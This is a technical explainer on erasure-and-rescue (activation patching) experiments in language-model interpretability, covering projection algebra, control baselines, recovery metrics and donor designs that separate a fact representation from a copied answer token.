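# Separating a content representation from a copied answer token in erasure-and-rescue experiments

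## How an erasure-and-rescue experiment works

An erasure-and-rescue experiment tests whether a language model uses a particular piece of information. The experimenter deletes part of the model's internal state while it processes a prompt and checks whether the output gets worse. Then the experimenter restores the deleted part, or inserts the matching part from another prompt, and checks whether the output returns or changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers explain a neural network's outputs by tracing its internal computation. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of models that keep several parallel internal streams, takes its title from this design. Many other papers treat it as a form of activation patching, the broader practice of overwriting a model's internal states in one run with states from another.

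A capable model continues the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, but a person would get from Dallas to Austin by first identifying Texas as the state, and a model may do something similar. Researchers call an unwritten intermediate step like Texas a bridge entity. An erasure-and-rescue experiment on this prompt would test whether part of the model's internal state encodes Texas and whether the model computes "Austin" from it. A comparison prompt replaces Dallas with Oakland, which makes the bridge entity California and the answer "Sacramento".

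### The residual stream and the word scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). A stack of layers then processes these vectors. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each token position keeps one running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back in. Layers also move information between positions, so information about Dallas can reach the last word of the prompt, "is".

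After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at "is" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with the vector is the token's score. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. The model outputs "Austin" when "Austin" has the highest score.

Every layer adds to the same vector, so the residual stream holds many pieces of information at once. Halfway through the layers, the vector at "is" may encode the city, the state of Texas, the language of the prompt, the fact that the question is about a capital, and perhaps already the word "Austin".

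### Erasing a component and putting one back

Deleting the whole vector would remove all of that, so researchers pick a subspace spanned by a few directions in the residual stream that they suspect encode the fact. Let the columns of a matrix U be an orthonormal basis for this subspace, meaning that each column has length one and is at right angles to the others. For a state h, the product UUᵀh is the projection of h onto the subspace, which is the part of h that lies inside it.

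Erasure replaces that part with its average over many prompts, which tells later layers nothing about this prompt in particular. With μ for the mean state:

erased state = h − UUᵀ(h − μ)

Some studies set the component to zero instead of the mean, μ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer the mean in their practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, because zero has no special meaning for an internal state.

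Rescue adds a component back. It comes from a donor run, whose state at the same layer and position is d, and it goes into the recipient run, the one under edit:

rescued state = h − UUᵀ(h − μ) + UUᵀ(d − μ)

The mean cancels, leaving (I − UUᵀ)h + UUᵀd, where I is the identity matrix. The result has the donor's component inside the subspace and the recipient's component everywhere else. Huang and Wang (2026) write their edit in this form in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*.

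Suppose, for example, that the residual stream had only three numbers, with mean μ = (1, 1, 1), and that the suspected subspace is the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The Dallas run has the state h = (8, 2, 2). Subtracting the mean gives (7, 1, 1), and its dot product with u is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. The Dallas component is therefore 5u = (3, 4, 0), and erasing it leaves (5, −2, 2). The Oakland run has the state d = (2, −6, 4). The same steps give a dot product of −5 and a component of (−3, −4, 0).

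Let these vectors go straight to an unembedding matrix with three rows: (0, 1, 0) for "Austin", (−1, −1, 0) for "Sacramento" and (0, 0, 0.5) for the uninformative word "the". The scores are then:

| Dallas run | Vector | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "the" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | (8, 2, 2) | 2 | −10 | 1 |
| Erased | (5, −2, 2) | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Rescued, Dallas donor | (8, 2, 2) | 2 | −10 | 1 |
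| Rescued, Oakland donor | (2, −6, 2) | −6 | 4 | 1 |

Erasure makes "Austin" a less likely output than "the". The Dallas donor restores "Austin", while the Oakland donor produces "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contains the word "Dallas".

With the Dallas donor, the rescued vector is identical to the untouched one. This holds for any subspace, because putting back exactly what was removed, in the same place, undoes the edit whatever the component contained. In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a subspace that many tasks share, at one layer, while three models were generating their answers, and collected the questions on which the removal flipped the model's choice. Restoring the component at every step where they had removed it rescued 100% of the flipped answers in all nine combinations of model and layer, as the algebra guarantees. Restoring it at the first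 step only is a real test, and that rescued between 65% and 100%.

Restoring a question's own component cannot show whether the subspace holds the answer to that question or something that many questions need. Another version of the experiment tested this by taking the component from a different question that the model had answered correctly. On one set of arithmetic questions, this rescued flipped answers about as often as the question's own component did, so the subspace probably holds something that many questions need.

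### Necessity and sufficiency

If erasing a component destroys the answer, researchers usually conclude that the component was necessary for it. If inserting the component into a run that lacks the answer restores it, they conclude that the component was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call the corresponding patching experiments noising and denoising, and stress that neither result implies the other.

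Their logic-gate illustration also applies to the Dallas example. Suppose the model stores Texas in two places, and either copy is enough to produce "Austin" (an OR gate). Erasing one copy changes nothing, so that copy looks unnecessary, but restoring it to a run that has lost both brings "Austin" back. Now suppose the model needs both Texas and the information that the question is about a capital (an AND gate). Erasing either one stops the model from answering "Austin", but restoring Texas alone to a run that lacks both doesn't bring the answer back.

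Huang and Wang found a wide gap of this sort in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. They showed it national flags and asked for the capital of the country, a two-step question much like the Dallas one. For the corrupted run, they replaced the flag with a plain grey image. When they restored the country-related component from the flag run, using the largest set of directions they tried, the model gave the correct capital in about 85% of cases. The component was both sufficient and necessary in only 15%. They attribute the gap to other components that also support the original answer, as in the OR gate.

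Both words therefore have a limited meaning here. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) explicitly uses them operationally. It counts a direction as sufficient if activating it improves the model's performance under the stated intervention, and does not claim logical sufficiency. A rescue shows that a component is enough given everything else still present in the recipient. An erasure may leave a second copy of the information in directions outside the subspace. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore gives more weight to a combination of results than to any one of them: ablation destroys a behaviour, patching restores it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

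### The floor and the ceiling

An edit to the residual stream can hurt or help the model's performance for reasons unrelated to the fact under study. The usual control is to make the same edit in an equal number of randomly chosen directions. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this control matters for erasure. In a small transformer with 128 numbers per state, which had learned to track how deeply brackets nest, deleting 32 random directions removed about 4% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and deleting 100 removed 59%. A large drop after a large erasure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the drop from deleting the same number of random directions.

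Rescue rates also need a random baseline. When Shao and colleagues patched along a random subspace in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they rescued 273 of 548 flipped answers at one layer. In another model, the same control rescued none or almost none at two of the three layers. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports a cruder control, which replaces the whole inserted state with a random vector of the same length. The patched runs still reached the correct final answer 20.7% of the time.

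A random subspace is a fairly weak control, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes this problem in its own experiment. In a stream of 5,120 numbers, k random directions capture roughly k/5,120 of a state's squared length, and the subspace under study captured far more. A larger effect than the random control's may therefore show only that the model uses these directions for something. In their erasures, Shao and colleagues matched the controls for the amount of activation removed as well as for dimension.

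The usual ceiling is the whole-state patch, which replaces the recipient's entire vector at a position with the donor's. If putting the complete Oakland state into the Dallas run does not produce "Sacramento", a few directions of that state probably won't either. In Huang and Wang's experiments, replacing the whole state redirected the answer every time on seven questions about a country, while their subspace edits often failed to redirect it for telephone calling codes. However, as *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes, changing an entire state shows where the model carries something important, but not which feature of the state matters.

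### Measuring how much of the answer came back

Studies score a rescue in different ways. Shao and colleagues count how many flipped answers return to the original. *Ablate and Rescue* compares the model's full probability distribution over next tokens before and after, and reports the share of the damage that the restoration undid. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the probability of the original answer.

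Their subject is chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes out before it answers. They wanted to know whether the internal features at work when a model answers after reasoning also support its answer when it responds directly. To find such features they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a residual-stream state as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Features active in both situations formed the shared set. The test then took the probability of the model's direct answer under three conditions:

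- base, with no edit;
- zeroed, with the whole state at the answer position set to zero;
- restored, with that zero vector replaced by the contribution of the shared features alone.

From these they computed:

recovery = (restored − zeroed) / (base − zeroed)

Suppose "Austin" had a probability of 0.80 at base, 0.05 after zeroing and 0.65 after restoration. Zeroing lowered the probability by 0.75 and restoration raised it by 0.60, so recovery is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. A value of 0 means that restoration recovered none of the lost probability, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. Values above 1 occur when the answer is more probable after restoration than at base.

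Averaged over five models and three multiple-choice datasets, recovery was 1.05 with the shared features and 0.45 with random feature sets of the same size. The gap varied widely across models and datasets. For Qwen3-8B on the science questions of ARC-Easy, recovery was 1.05 with the shared features and 0.08 with the random ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on the logic questions of LogiQA, it was 1.02 and 0.92, and the shared features beat the random ones in only 63.5% of examples.

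Part of the reason is how Wang and colleagues drew the random sets. They sampled from all the features active in the direct answer, and a large part of those are shared features. In the Llama case, about 13 of some 18 active features were shared, so any random set of 13 had to include at least eight or nine of the shared features it was meant to be compared with. If anything, this overlap makes the floor too high and the comparison harder to pass. It also means that 0.45 doesn't measure how much unrelated features would restore. The Qwen models, with roughly half of their active features shared, still passed by a wide margin.

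The most direct test of what the features contain is a control for the answer letters. Wang and colleagues fed the model each letter from A to D alone, recorded which features activated, and treated those as the features that encode the letter. They then repeated the erasure but spared the letter's features. The erasure kept 99.7% of its effect on average, so the spared features alone could not sustain the answer.

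This is decent evidence that those particular features don't carry the answer, but Wang and colleagues ran the control only on the erasure and did not repeat the rescue without the letter features. The features that respond when a model has just read "B" may also differ from the ones that make it output "B" next. The control applies only where the answers are fixed letters. For an open question such as the Dallas one, the experimenter would need another way to find the directions that stand for "Austin".

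### What a returning answer leaves open

In the recovery test, the donor and recipient share the same question and answer. Anything in the state that raises the answer's score counts as recovery, so if the answer is "Austin", a subspace that encodes only that word would restore it.

Huang and Wang's flag experiment includes a case of this. Besides the country-related components, they restored components along directions for the name of the capital itself, such as "Ottawa" for the Canadian flag, in its various spellings and translations. Restoring the components for the widest set of these word forms brought back the correct answer every time. The rescue also works perfectly in the three-number example, where nothing represents Texas and the direction u acts directly on the word scores.

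The content reading of a successful rescue is that the subspace encodes the underlying fact, Texas, and later layers compute "Austin" from it. The answer-token reading is that the subspace carries the word "Austin", and later layers only pass it to the output.

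## Why a returning answer fits both readings, and which trials separate them

In the usual experiment, every prompt that leads the model to Texas also leads it to Austin, both when the experimenter looks for the subspace and when a donor run supplies the component. A successful rescue therefore fits the content reading and the answer-token reading equally well. To separate the two readings, the experimenter needs trials in which one fact leads to different answers, or different facts lead to the same answer.

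### How a single question ties the fact to the answer

Let f be the fact that a prompt leads to, and let g be the question, treated as a function that turns a fact into an answer. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", f is Texas and g(f) is "Austin". Take the residual-stream vectors at "is" for many prompts about the same US state and average them. A simple model of that average is:

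average vector for f = μ + a(f) + b(g(f))

μ is again the mean state, a(f) encodes the fact, and b(g(f)) raises the score of the answer word. Later layers use a(f) under the content reading, but only b(g(f)) under the answer-token reading.

A common way to find the subspace is to sort the prompts by fact, average each group, and take the directions in which the group averages differ from μ. The Texas average differs from μ by a(Texas) + b(Austin). This sum lies in the subspace, so erasure removes both terms and rescue returns both.

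Sorting by answer instead wouldn't help. Each US state has a different capital, so g is one-to-one and sorting by capital produces the same groups. A classifier trained to detect "Texas" in these vectors would have the same training data as one trained to detect "Austin". This holds even if the vector is not a sum of two terms.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first encodes the fact (2 for California, −2 for Texas), and the second encodes the answer word (1 for "Sacramento", −1 for "Austin"). Let μ be zero. The group averages are then (2, 1) for California and (−2, −1) for Texas, and the subspace is the line through them. Erasure sends both averages to (0, 0), and rescue restores both numbers at once. The experimenter would see the same outputs in every trial whether later layers read only the first number or only the second.

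### What the donor has to change

Restoring the recipient's own component undoes the edit, so both readings predict "Austin". A donor from another run doesn't distinguish them either if it shares the recipient's question and fact. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, for example, the donor vector comes from the model's written reasoning about a maths problem, and the recipient answers the same problem directly. The result would count as a recovery whether the vector encoded a useful intermediate quantity or the final number.

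So the donor needs a different fact. Write f_d for the donor's fact, g_d for the donor's question and g_r for the recipient's question. The two readings then predict:

- content reading: g_r(f_d), the recipient's question applied to the donor's fact;
- answer-token reading: g_d(f_d), the donor's own answer.

A trial separates the two readings only if they predict different answers. An Oakland donor whose prompt also asks for the capital doesn't separate them, because both predict "Sacramento". Getting "Sacramento" from it does show that the component holds something specific to California or its capital, which is more than an own-component rescue can show. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, makes the general point that the choice of counterfactual input (the prompt that supplies the inserted values) largely defines the task.

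### Three ways to break the tie

One remedy is to vary the question while looking for the subspace. Suppose the experimenter averages over four kinds of prompt, which ask for the US state's name, capital, nickname or postal abbreviation. The California average is then μ plus the full fact term, a(California), and a quarter of each of the four answer terms. In multiple-choice tasks, changing the answer letters or their order has a similar effect, and *MIB* includes counterfactual inputs of both kinds.

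Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran a similar experiment with translation. They gave Llama 2 7B several donor prompts that translate the word for "book" between different languages, took the vectors at the word to be translated, and averaged them. When they inserted the averages into a run that was translating "lemon" from French to Chinese, from one of the earlier layers onwards, the model's main output was the Chinese word for "book". Averaging over languages even improved the translation. If the inserted vectors had mainly carried the donor prompts' output words, mixing several languages should have made it worse.

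Another remedy uses pairs of facts with equal answers. "Does the state containing Dallas border Mexico?" and the same question about Oakland both have the answer "Yes". Subtract the California average from the Texas average, and the answer terms cancel:

[μ + a(Texas) + b(Yes)] − [μ + a(California) + b(Yes)] = a(Texas) − a(California)

The experimenter can now use this direction in the capital question, where the answers differ. If moving the Dallas run along this direction changes "Austin" to "Sacramento", the change can't come from an answer word that the direction picked up in the Mexico question. The averages need to include several cities for each US state, or their difference will also contain what distinguishes Dallas from Oakland. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) uses sums with equal results, such as 25 +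 7 and 14 + 18, for the same purpose.

The most direct remedy is a donor prompt with a different question as well as a different fact. For example, an experimenter could take the component from "the state containing Oakland is", where the model answers "California", and insert it into the run that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The output should be "Sacramento" if later layers compute with the fact that the state is California, and "California" if they only pass on the donor's answer word.

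### What each reading predicts

The recipient in every row below is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The predictions assume that the edit can transfer the donor's answer word.

| Donor prompt | Content reading | Answer-token reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Austin | Austin |
| The capital of the state containing Oakland is | Sacramento | Sacramento |
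| The state containing Oakland is | Sacramento | California |
| Does the state containing Oakland border Mexico? | Sacramento | Yes |
| The state containing Dallas is | Austin | Texas |

With the donor "the state containing Oakland is", the word "California" is both the donor's answer and the bridge entity. An output of "Sacramento" would show that later layers compute with what they received, but not that the model encodes the fact separately from the word, because those layers might look up the capital from the output direction for "California". The Mexico question avoids this problem because later layers cannot derive "Sacramento" from the answer "Yes" alone.

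With either donor, the component could still be carrying "Oakland", with later layers working out both remaining steps. It would then carry content, but not the bridge entity.

The last donor shares the recipient's fact, so an edit with no effect would also produce "Austin". "Austin" therefore counts as evidence only if erasure alone had destroyed the answer. An output of "Texas" would immediately count against the content reading.

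In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) used donor runs that differ from the recipient in only one respect. They trained small transformers to report the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. For N = 255 and B = 16, the digit at position 0 is 15. They replaced what the output positions read from the token for D, at every layer, with the values from a donor run. If this route carried the answer, a donor with a different N or B should change the output as effectively as a donor with a different D.

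Donors with a different D made the models give the donor's answer in 99.84% of trials, while donors that differed only in N or only in B left every answer unchanged. The route therefore carried the requested digit position. Simple linear readouts could also recover quantities that depend on N and B, such as N/Bᴰ, from the vectors at the same token. The intermediate result was therefore available at that token, but the output positions did not take it from there.

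### A trap in the choice of subspace

A donor with a different question can still give a misleading result if the experimenter fitted the subspace on the capital question alone. We can extend the earlier example with a third number for the name of the US state as an output word (1 for "California", −1 for "Texas"). The donor "the state containing Oakland is" then has the vector (2, 0, 1), where 2 represents the fact that the state is California, 0 means that no capital is present, and 1 represents the answer word "California".

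The subspace is still the line through (2, 1, 0). The dot product of the donor's vector with (2, 1, 0) is 4, and the squared length of (2, 1, 0) is 5, so the donor's component is 0.8 × (2, 1, 0) = (1.6, 0.8, 0). Inserting it gives the recipient 80% of the answer term for "Sacramento", a word absent from the donor's vector. The word "California" has disappeared. Later layers that only pass on answer words would output "Sacramento", and the experimenter would record a success for the content reading.

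Fitting the subspace on both questions fixes this. The subspace then contains (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), so the patch copies the donor's vector unchanged, with the full fact and no trace of "Sacramento". A whole-state patch does this too, but it also copies everything else in the vector, including which question the donor was answering.

### Scoring the outputs

It is better to sort the outputs into four bins: the computed answer, the donor's own answer, the original answer, and anything else. A yes-or-no score for whether the answer changed would not separate the first two. In an arithmetic example from Zhang and Lu (2026), *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, the recipient starts at 10, sets the value to 2 and adds 3, giving 5. The donor starts at 10, adds 2 to reach 12 and removes 1, giving 11. Moving the donor's intermediate value into the recipient should give 12 + 3 = 15. In their experiment,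 nearly all the outputs were the original answer, and none of 384 edits produced the computed answer.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an experimenter runs 200 trials. In each, the recipient is a capital question about a Texan city, and the donor is a "which state?" question about a Californian city. The control is the usual random subspace of equal dimension.

| Output (invented data) | Subspace edit | Random-subspace control | Difference |
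| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sacramento (computed answer) | 96 (48%) | 4 (2%) | +46 points |
| California (donor's own answer) | 38 (19%) | 6 (3%) | +16 points |
| Austin (original answer) | 42 (21%) | 176 (88%) | −67 points |
| Other | 24 (12%) | 14 (7%) | +5 points |

With 200 trials in each column, the 95% margins on the first two differences are about 7 and 6 points, so both effects are real. Each reading therefore fits some of the trials. In nearly half, later layers used the component as a fact, and in a smaller share the model output the donor's word. Accepting only one reading would mean ignoring one of these results. If the donors had also asked for the capital, and the model had treated the components in the same way, all 134 of these outputs would have been "Sacramento".

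The control column doesn't remove every error. An edit may disrupt the computation enough to leave the model guessing, and some guesses will match the computed answer. A random-subspace control doesn't account for these matches when the random edit is less disruptive, as it is here, where it left 176 answers unchanged.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) controls for guessing by using the other wrong answers as the baseline. Each prompt contains a passage and its own random table, which assigns a symbol to each of four languages, and asks for the symbol of the passage's language. The computed answer is the symbol that the recipient's table gives to the donor's language. A model that guesses among the four symbols will give each one 25% of the time, so subtracting the average rate of the other wrong symbols from the rate of the computed answer leaves zero. Comparing with the unedited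 run would have left 25 points of false effect, a mistake that gave Mazaheri six false positives in one run. In the invented data, if no other capital appeared more than twice, guessing could explain only one or two of the 96 "Sacramento" outputs.

Some outputs already match the donor's value before the edit. In another experiment, on counting objects in pictures, Zhang and Lu found that 10 of 26 outputs equalled the donor's value after an edit at one layer. Nine of those 10 had matched beforehand, because the counts are small numbers and often coincide. An output should count as an effect of the edit only if it didn't match before.

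The results also depend on which donors are paired with which recipients. Mazaheri redrew the pairs four times on an object-tracking task and tested 42 components of the model each time. In each draw, between 15 and 23 components had a significant effect, but only 14 did in all four.

The donor's own answer is also weaker evidence for copying than it looks. Suppose that 14 of the 24 "other" outputs in the invented data are "Texas". "Texas" answers the donor's question using the recipient's fact, so the edit must have moved the question in those trials. If the edit can move the question, later layers may have computed some of the 38 "California" outputs from the donor's fact and question, rather than copying the answer.

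Dumas and colleagues observed this kind of transfer when the donor run translated "book" from German to Italian and the recipient translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. They replaced the whole vector at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, and scored all four combinations of concept and output language. Up to layer 11, the main output was still the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16, it was the Italian word for "lemon", so the donor's question had moved without its fact. At later layers, it was the Italian word for "book". The Chinese word for "book", the computed answer, was not the main output at any layer. The late result could therefore be a copied Italian word or one the model produced from the concept and the language. A subspace edit that leaves the recipient's question in place would remove this doubt, and the number of "Texas" outputs shows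 whether the edit has succeeded.

### A state swap in latent chain-of-thought models

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) reports a swap test that has strong results but raises the same question. Latent chain-of-thought models carry out intermediate reasoning in a short series of vectors instead of written words. The paper studies a three-layer transformer trained with CODI, a method that teaches a model to do in six such vectors what a teacher does in written steps.

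The model receives three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and works modulo 50, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by 50:

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1

answer = s₂x₃ + 1

Here s₂ plays the role of Texas and x₃ that of the question. For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, s₂ is 13 and the answer is 92, which leaves 42. For 5, 2 and 7, s₂ is 11 and the answer is 78, which leaves 28.

Liang and Pan paired prompts like these, with the same x₃ and a different s₂, and replaced the recipient's whole vector at one position with the donor's. Swapping at the marker that opens the latent steps, just after the three inputs, changed the answer in 98.7% of cases and turned it into the donor's answer in 90.1%. The rate of flips to the donor's answer was 80.1% at the first latent step and 71.5% at the second, then fell to 0.5% by the fifth and zero at the sixth.

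With 50 possible answers, a damaged model would rarely output the donor's answer by chance, so the early vectors carry something specific that determines the output. But because the donor and recipient share x₃, the recipient outputs 28 whether the vector carries the finished answer or carries s₂ = 11, from which the recipient computes 11 × 7 + 1. The same problem arises with the Oakland donor whose prompt asks for the capital. A donor with the inputs 5, 2 and 9 would separate the two readings, because the recipient would output 0 if it copied the donor's answer and 28 if it computed the answer from s₂.

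Another experiment in the same paper provides much of the missing evidence. Liang and Pan corrupted x₃ by doubling it, then inserted vectors from the uncorrupted run, so the donor and recipient now share s₂ but differ in x₃. For example, a donor with inputs 3, 4 and 7 has the answer 42, while the recipient has inputs 3, 4 and 14 and the answer 33. If the latent steps held the finished answer, inserting the donor's vectors should bring back 42. The recovery rate was 0% at all six steps.

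An inert position would also give 0%, but the swaps had already shown that the first two steps are far from inert. Together, the two experiments make the answer-token reading hard to maintain for those steps. The evidence is less complete for the opening marker, where the swap had the strongest effect, because Liang and Pan report only that recovery was concentrated at the position where the model produces its answer. The outputs also don't show whether an early vector holds s₂ = 13 or still holds 3 and 4 separately, since both lead to the same answer.

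The late steps still hold usable information, so their near-zero rates do not show that s₂ is absent. In a further test, Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from reading any of the latent steps or their two markers except one. The third step alone was enough for 94% accuracy, the fourth for 80% and the fifth for 47%. Swapping one of these steps probably has little effect because the earlier steps continue to supply the recipient's value, as in an OR gate.

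The same group later ran the missing trial on a different architecture, the looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same few layers many times (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026, *Beyond the Training Horizon*). The task was to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next in an artificial knowledge graph. In trials with one of their two models, the donor and recipient had different next relations, and the model applied the recipient's relation to the donor's entity more than 90% of the time.

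In the other model, donors again shared all their relations with the recipient, so the donor's own answer equalled the computed one. Token order helps rule out a copied answer here, because each position can read only earlier positions. Liang and colleagues took the donor's vector at the fifth of 14 relations, where the model had no access to the last nine, so the vector can't contain the final answer. The output was still the answer to the donor's chain in 73.4% of trials. Token order doesn't help rule out copying in the latent chain-of-thought experiment, because the model has read x₃ before it reaches the first swapped position.

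Other trials used donors that had reached the same entity as the recipient by a different route. If only the entity mattered, the swap would change nothing. Without any edit, the model gave the correct next entity a probability of 0.745. A donor with a different entity reduced this to 0.038, and a donor with the same entity reduced it to 0.344. The entity accounts for a large part of the effect, but replacing the whole vector also disrupts the computation in other ways.

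## Controlling for the answer token's direction

Giving the donor a different question separates the fact from the answer in the prompts. An experimenter can also try to separate them inside the residual stream, by estimating the direction that raises the score of "Austin" and editing it separately from the rest of the subspace. This method needs no new questions, so it also works on data in which every fact comes with a single answer, but it depends heavily on how well the estimate matches the direction the model uses.

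### Estimating the direction

The simplest estimate is w, the answer's row of the unembedding matrix. After the last layer, moving the state along w raises the score of "Austin". Using w at an earlier layer assumes that later layers leave the vector's coordinates roughly unchanged. The logit lens, a common way to read words from intermediate states, relies on the same assumption. It multiplies the state at any layer by the unembedding matrix and lists the highest-scoring words. The results are sensible near the output but often meaningless in early layers.

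The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for what the layers in between do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it. Take a state h at some layer, and the final state h_final at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian ∂h_final/∂h is a square matrix of slopes, and each entry gives the change in one number of h_final per unit change in one number of h. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

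J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

J-lens direction for a token = Jᵀw

A small change δ in h changes the final state by about Jδ, and so the token's score by about w · Jδ = (Jᵀw) · δ. So on average, a small step of fixed length raises the score most when it points along Jᵀw. Each layer has its own J. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Class means can be computed without the unembedding matrix. The experimenter groups prompts by the model's answer, averages the last-token vectors in each group, and subtracts one average from another. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, did this with prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from June is". Twelve starting months and twelve intervals make 144 prompts, and each month is the right answer to twelve of them. Each group of twelve contains every starting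 month and every interval once, so whatever the vectors encode about the starting month alone or the interval alone cancels in the subtraction. The cancellation is only approximate, because Haim and McNamee grouped the prompts by the models' own answers, which were right 70% to 95% of the time.

Each answer to the capital question goes with a single fact, so the experimenter would need other prompts with the answer "Austin", such as one asking for the first name of the actor who played Elvis Presley in the 2022 film. Even a well-balanced average over prompts with the same answer contains everything those prompts share. In the calendar task, that includes the concept of August as well as the word.

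Each row or J-lens direction corresponds to a single token, but most words have several tokens, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. A careful control therefore uses the span of the directions for several of these tokens.

### Four controls

Let the columns of A be an orthonormal basis for the answer directions. With a Dallas recipient and an Oakland donor, A should cover both "Austin" and "Sacramento", because the edit removes "Austin" and may insert "Sacramento".

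The most obvious control is to erase only the component along A. The opposite control erases both A and the suspected subspace, then restores only the component along A. A copy projection removes the answer directions from the suspected subspace before any edit. The experimenter replaces the basis U with an orthonormal basis for the columns of

(I − AAᵀ)U

and then runs the erasure and the rescue as before. The same projection can remove the directions for "Dallas" and "Oakland", in case the subspace carries only the name of the city.

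For a Dallas donor and a Dallas recipient, the two readings predict:

| Control | Content reading | Answer-token reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erase only the answer direction | "Austin" survives | "Austin" disappears |
| Rescue with the answer direction alone | "Austin" stays away | "Austin" returns |
| Rescue with the projected subspace | "Austin" returns | "Austin" stays away |

These predictions apply only at a layer where the model has not yet computed the answer from the fact. Closer to the output, erasing the answer direction stops the model from answering "Austin" under either interpretation, because the model can't output a word without raising its score. When the rescue restores only the answer direction, it must also use the same amount of it as the donor run contains, because a large enough step along that direction makes almost any model output "Austin", whatever it normally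 computes.

Another control suits broad ablations, which remove many directions at once. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position, across a band of layers. Removing the direction for the answer itself, such as "Austin", would be expected to cause a wrong answer, so they left in place the directions for the ten most likely output tokens of the unedited run. The strongest version of this ablation still reduced accuracy to near zero on two-step questions, which the unedited model answered almost perfectly. Most next-word predictions on ordinary text stayed the same, and so did scores on tasks such as sentiment classification.

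So the model seems to need more than its most likely output words to answer two-step questions. But skipping a direction is a weaker control than projecting it out, because if the "Texas" and "Austin" directions overlap, removing the component along "Texas" also removes part of the component along "Austin".

### How projection removes part of the fact

Overlap is also a problem for the copy projection. Suppose the fact direction is f = (0.8, 0.6) and the answer direction is a = (1, 0). Both have length one, so their dot product, 0.8, is the cosine of the angle between them. A donor run about Texas supplies the component 5f = (4, 3). Projecting out a sets the first number to zero and leaves (0, 3).

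Suppose also that the later layers use only the fact. They take the dot product of what they receive with f, and the model outputs "Austin" if the result is above 2.5. The full component gives 5, so the rescue works. The projected component gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the rescue fails. An experimenter would probably conclude that the subspace carried only the answer word, even though the content reading is true by construction.

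The share kept is the squared length of the component after projection divided by its squared length before:

share kept = |c − AAᵀc|² / |c|²

With a single fact direction and a single answer direction, the fraction of the fact direction's squared length that remains after removing the answer direction is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between them. Here that fraction is 9/25 = 0.36. The signal that reaches the later layers is multiplied by the same factor, falling from 5 to 1.8.

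Now take five prompts in which the full component gives signals of different strength:

| Signal from the full component | After projection, cosine 0.8 | After projection, cosine 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 3.24 | 8.19 |
| 6 | 2.16 | 5.46 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 2.73 |
| Rescued (signal above 2.5): 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With a cosine of 0.8, the share kept is 0.36 and projection cuts the rescue rate from 100% to 20%, even though the answer word plays no role in this example. With a cosine of 0.3, the share kept is 0.91 and every rescue still works. A failed rescue after projection is therefore weak evidence against the content reading at a share of 0.36, and much stronger evidence at 0.91.

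To check how much a null result means, the experimenter can shrink the full component to 36% of its strength, without projecting anything out, and run the rescue with this weakened copy. In the example, the weakened copy also rescues one prompt in five, so the projected component did no worse. If the weakened copy had rescued most prompts and the projected component none, the missing answer direction would be the likely cause. The share kept is only a guide, because the later layers may not read along f. If they read along (0, 1) instead, the projection doesn't change what they read.

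A poor estimate of the answer direction causes the opposite error. Suppose the true direction is (0.96, 0.28), and the experimenter projects out (1, 0). An answer component of strength 10 is then (9.6, 2.8), and the projection leaves (0, 2.8). If this remainder is enough to bring back "Austin", the experimenter will attribute the rescue to the fact when the answer word caused it. To check for this, the experimenter can apply the same projection to a component that contains only the answer word, then attempt a rescue with what remains. That rescue should fail.

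### Erasing one word's direction in three models

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared the effect of erasing an answer word with the effect of erasing another relevant word. They used one ordinary transformer (Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers) and two looped transformers. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times.

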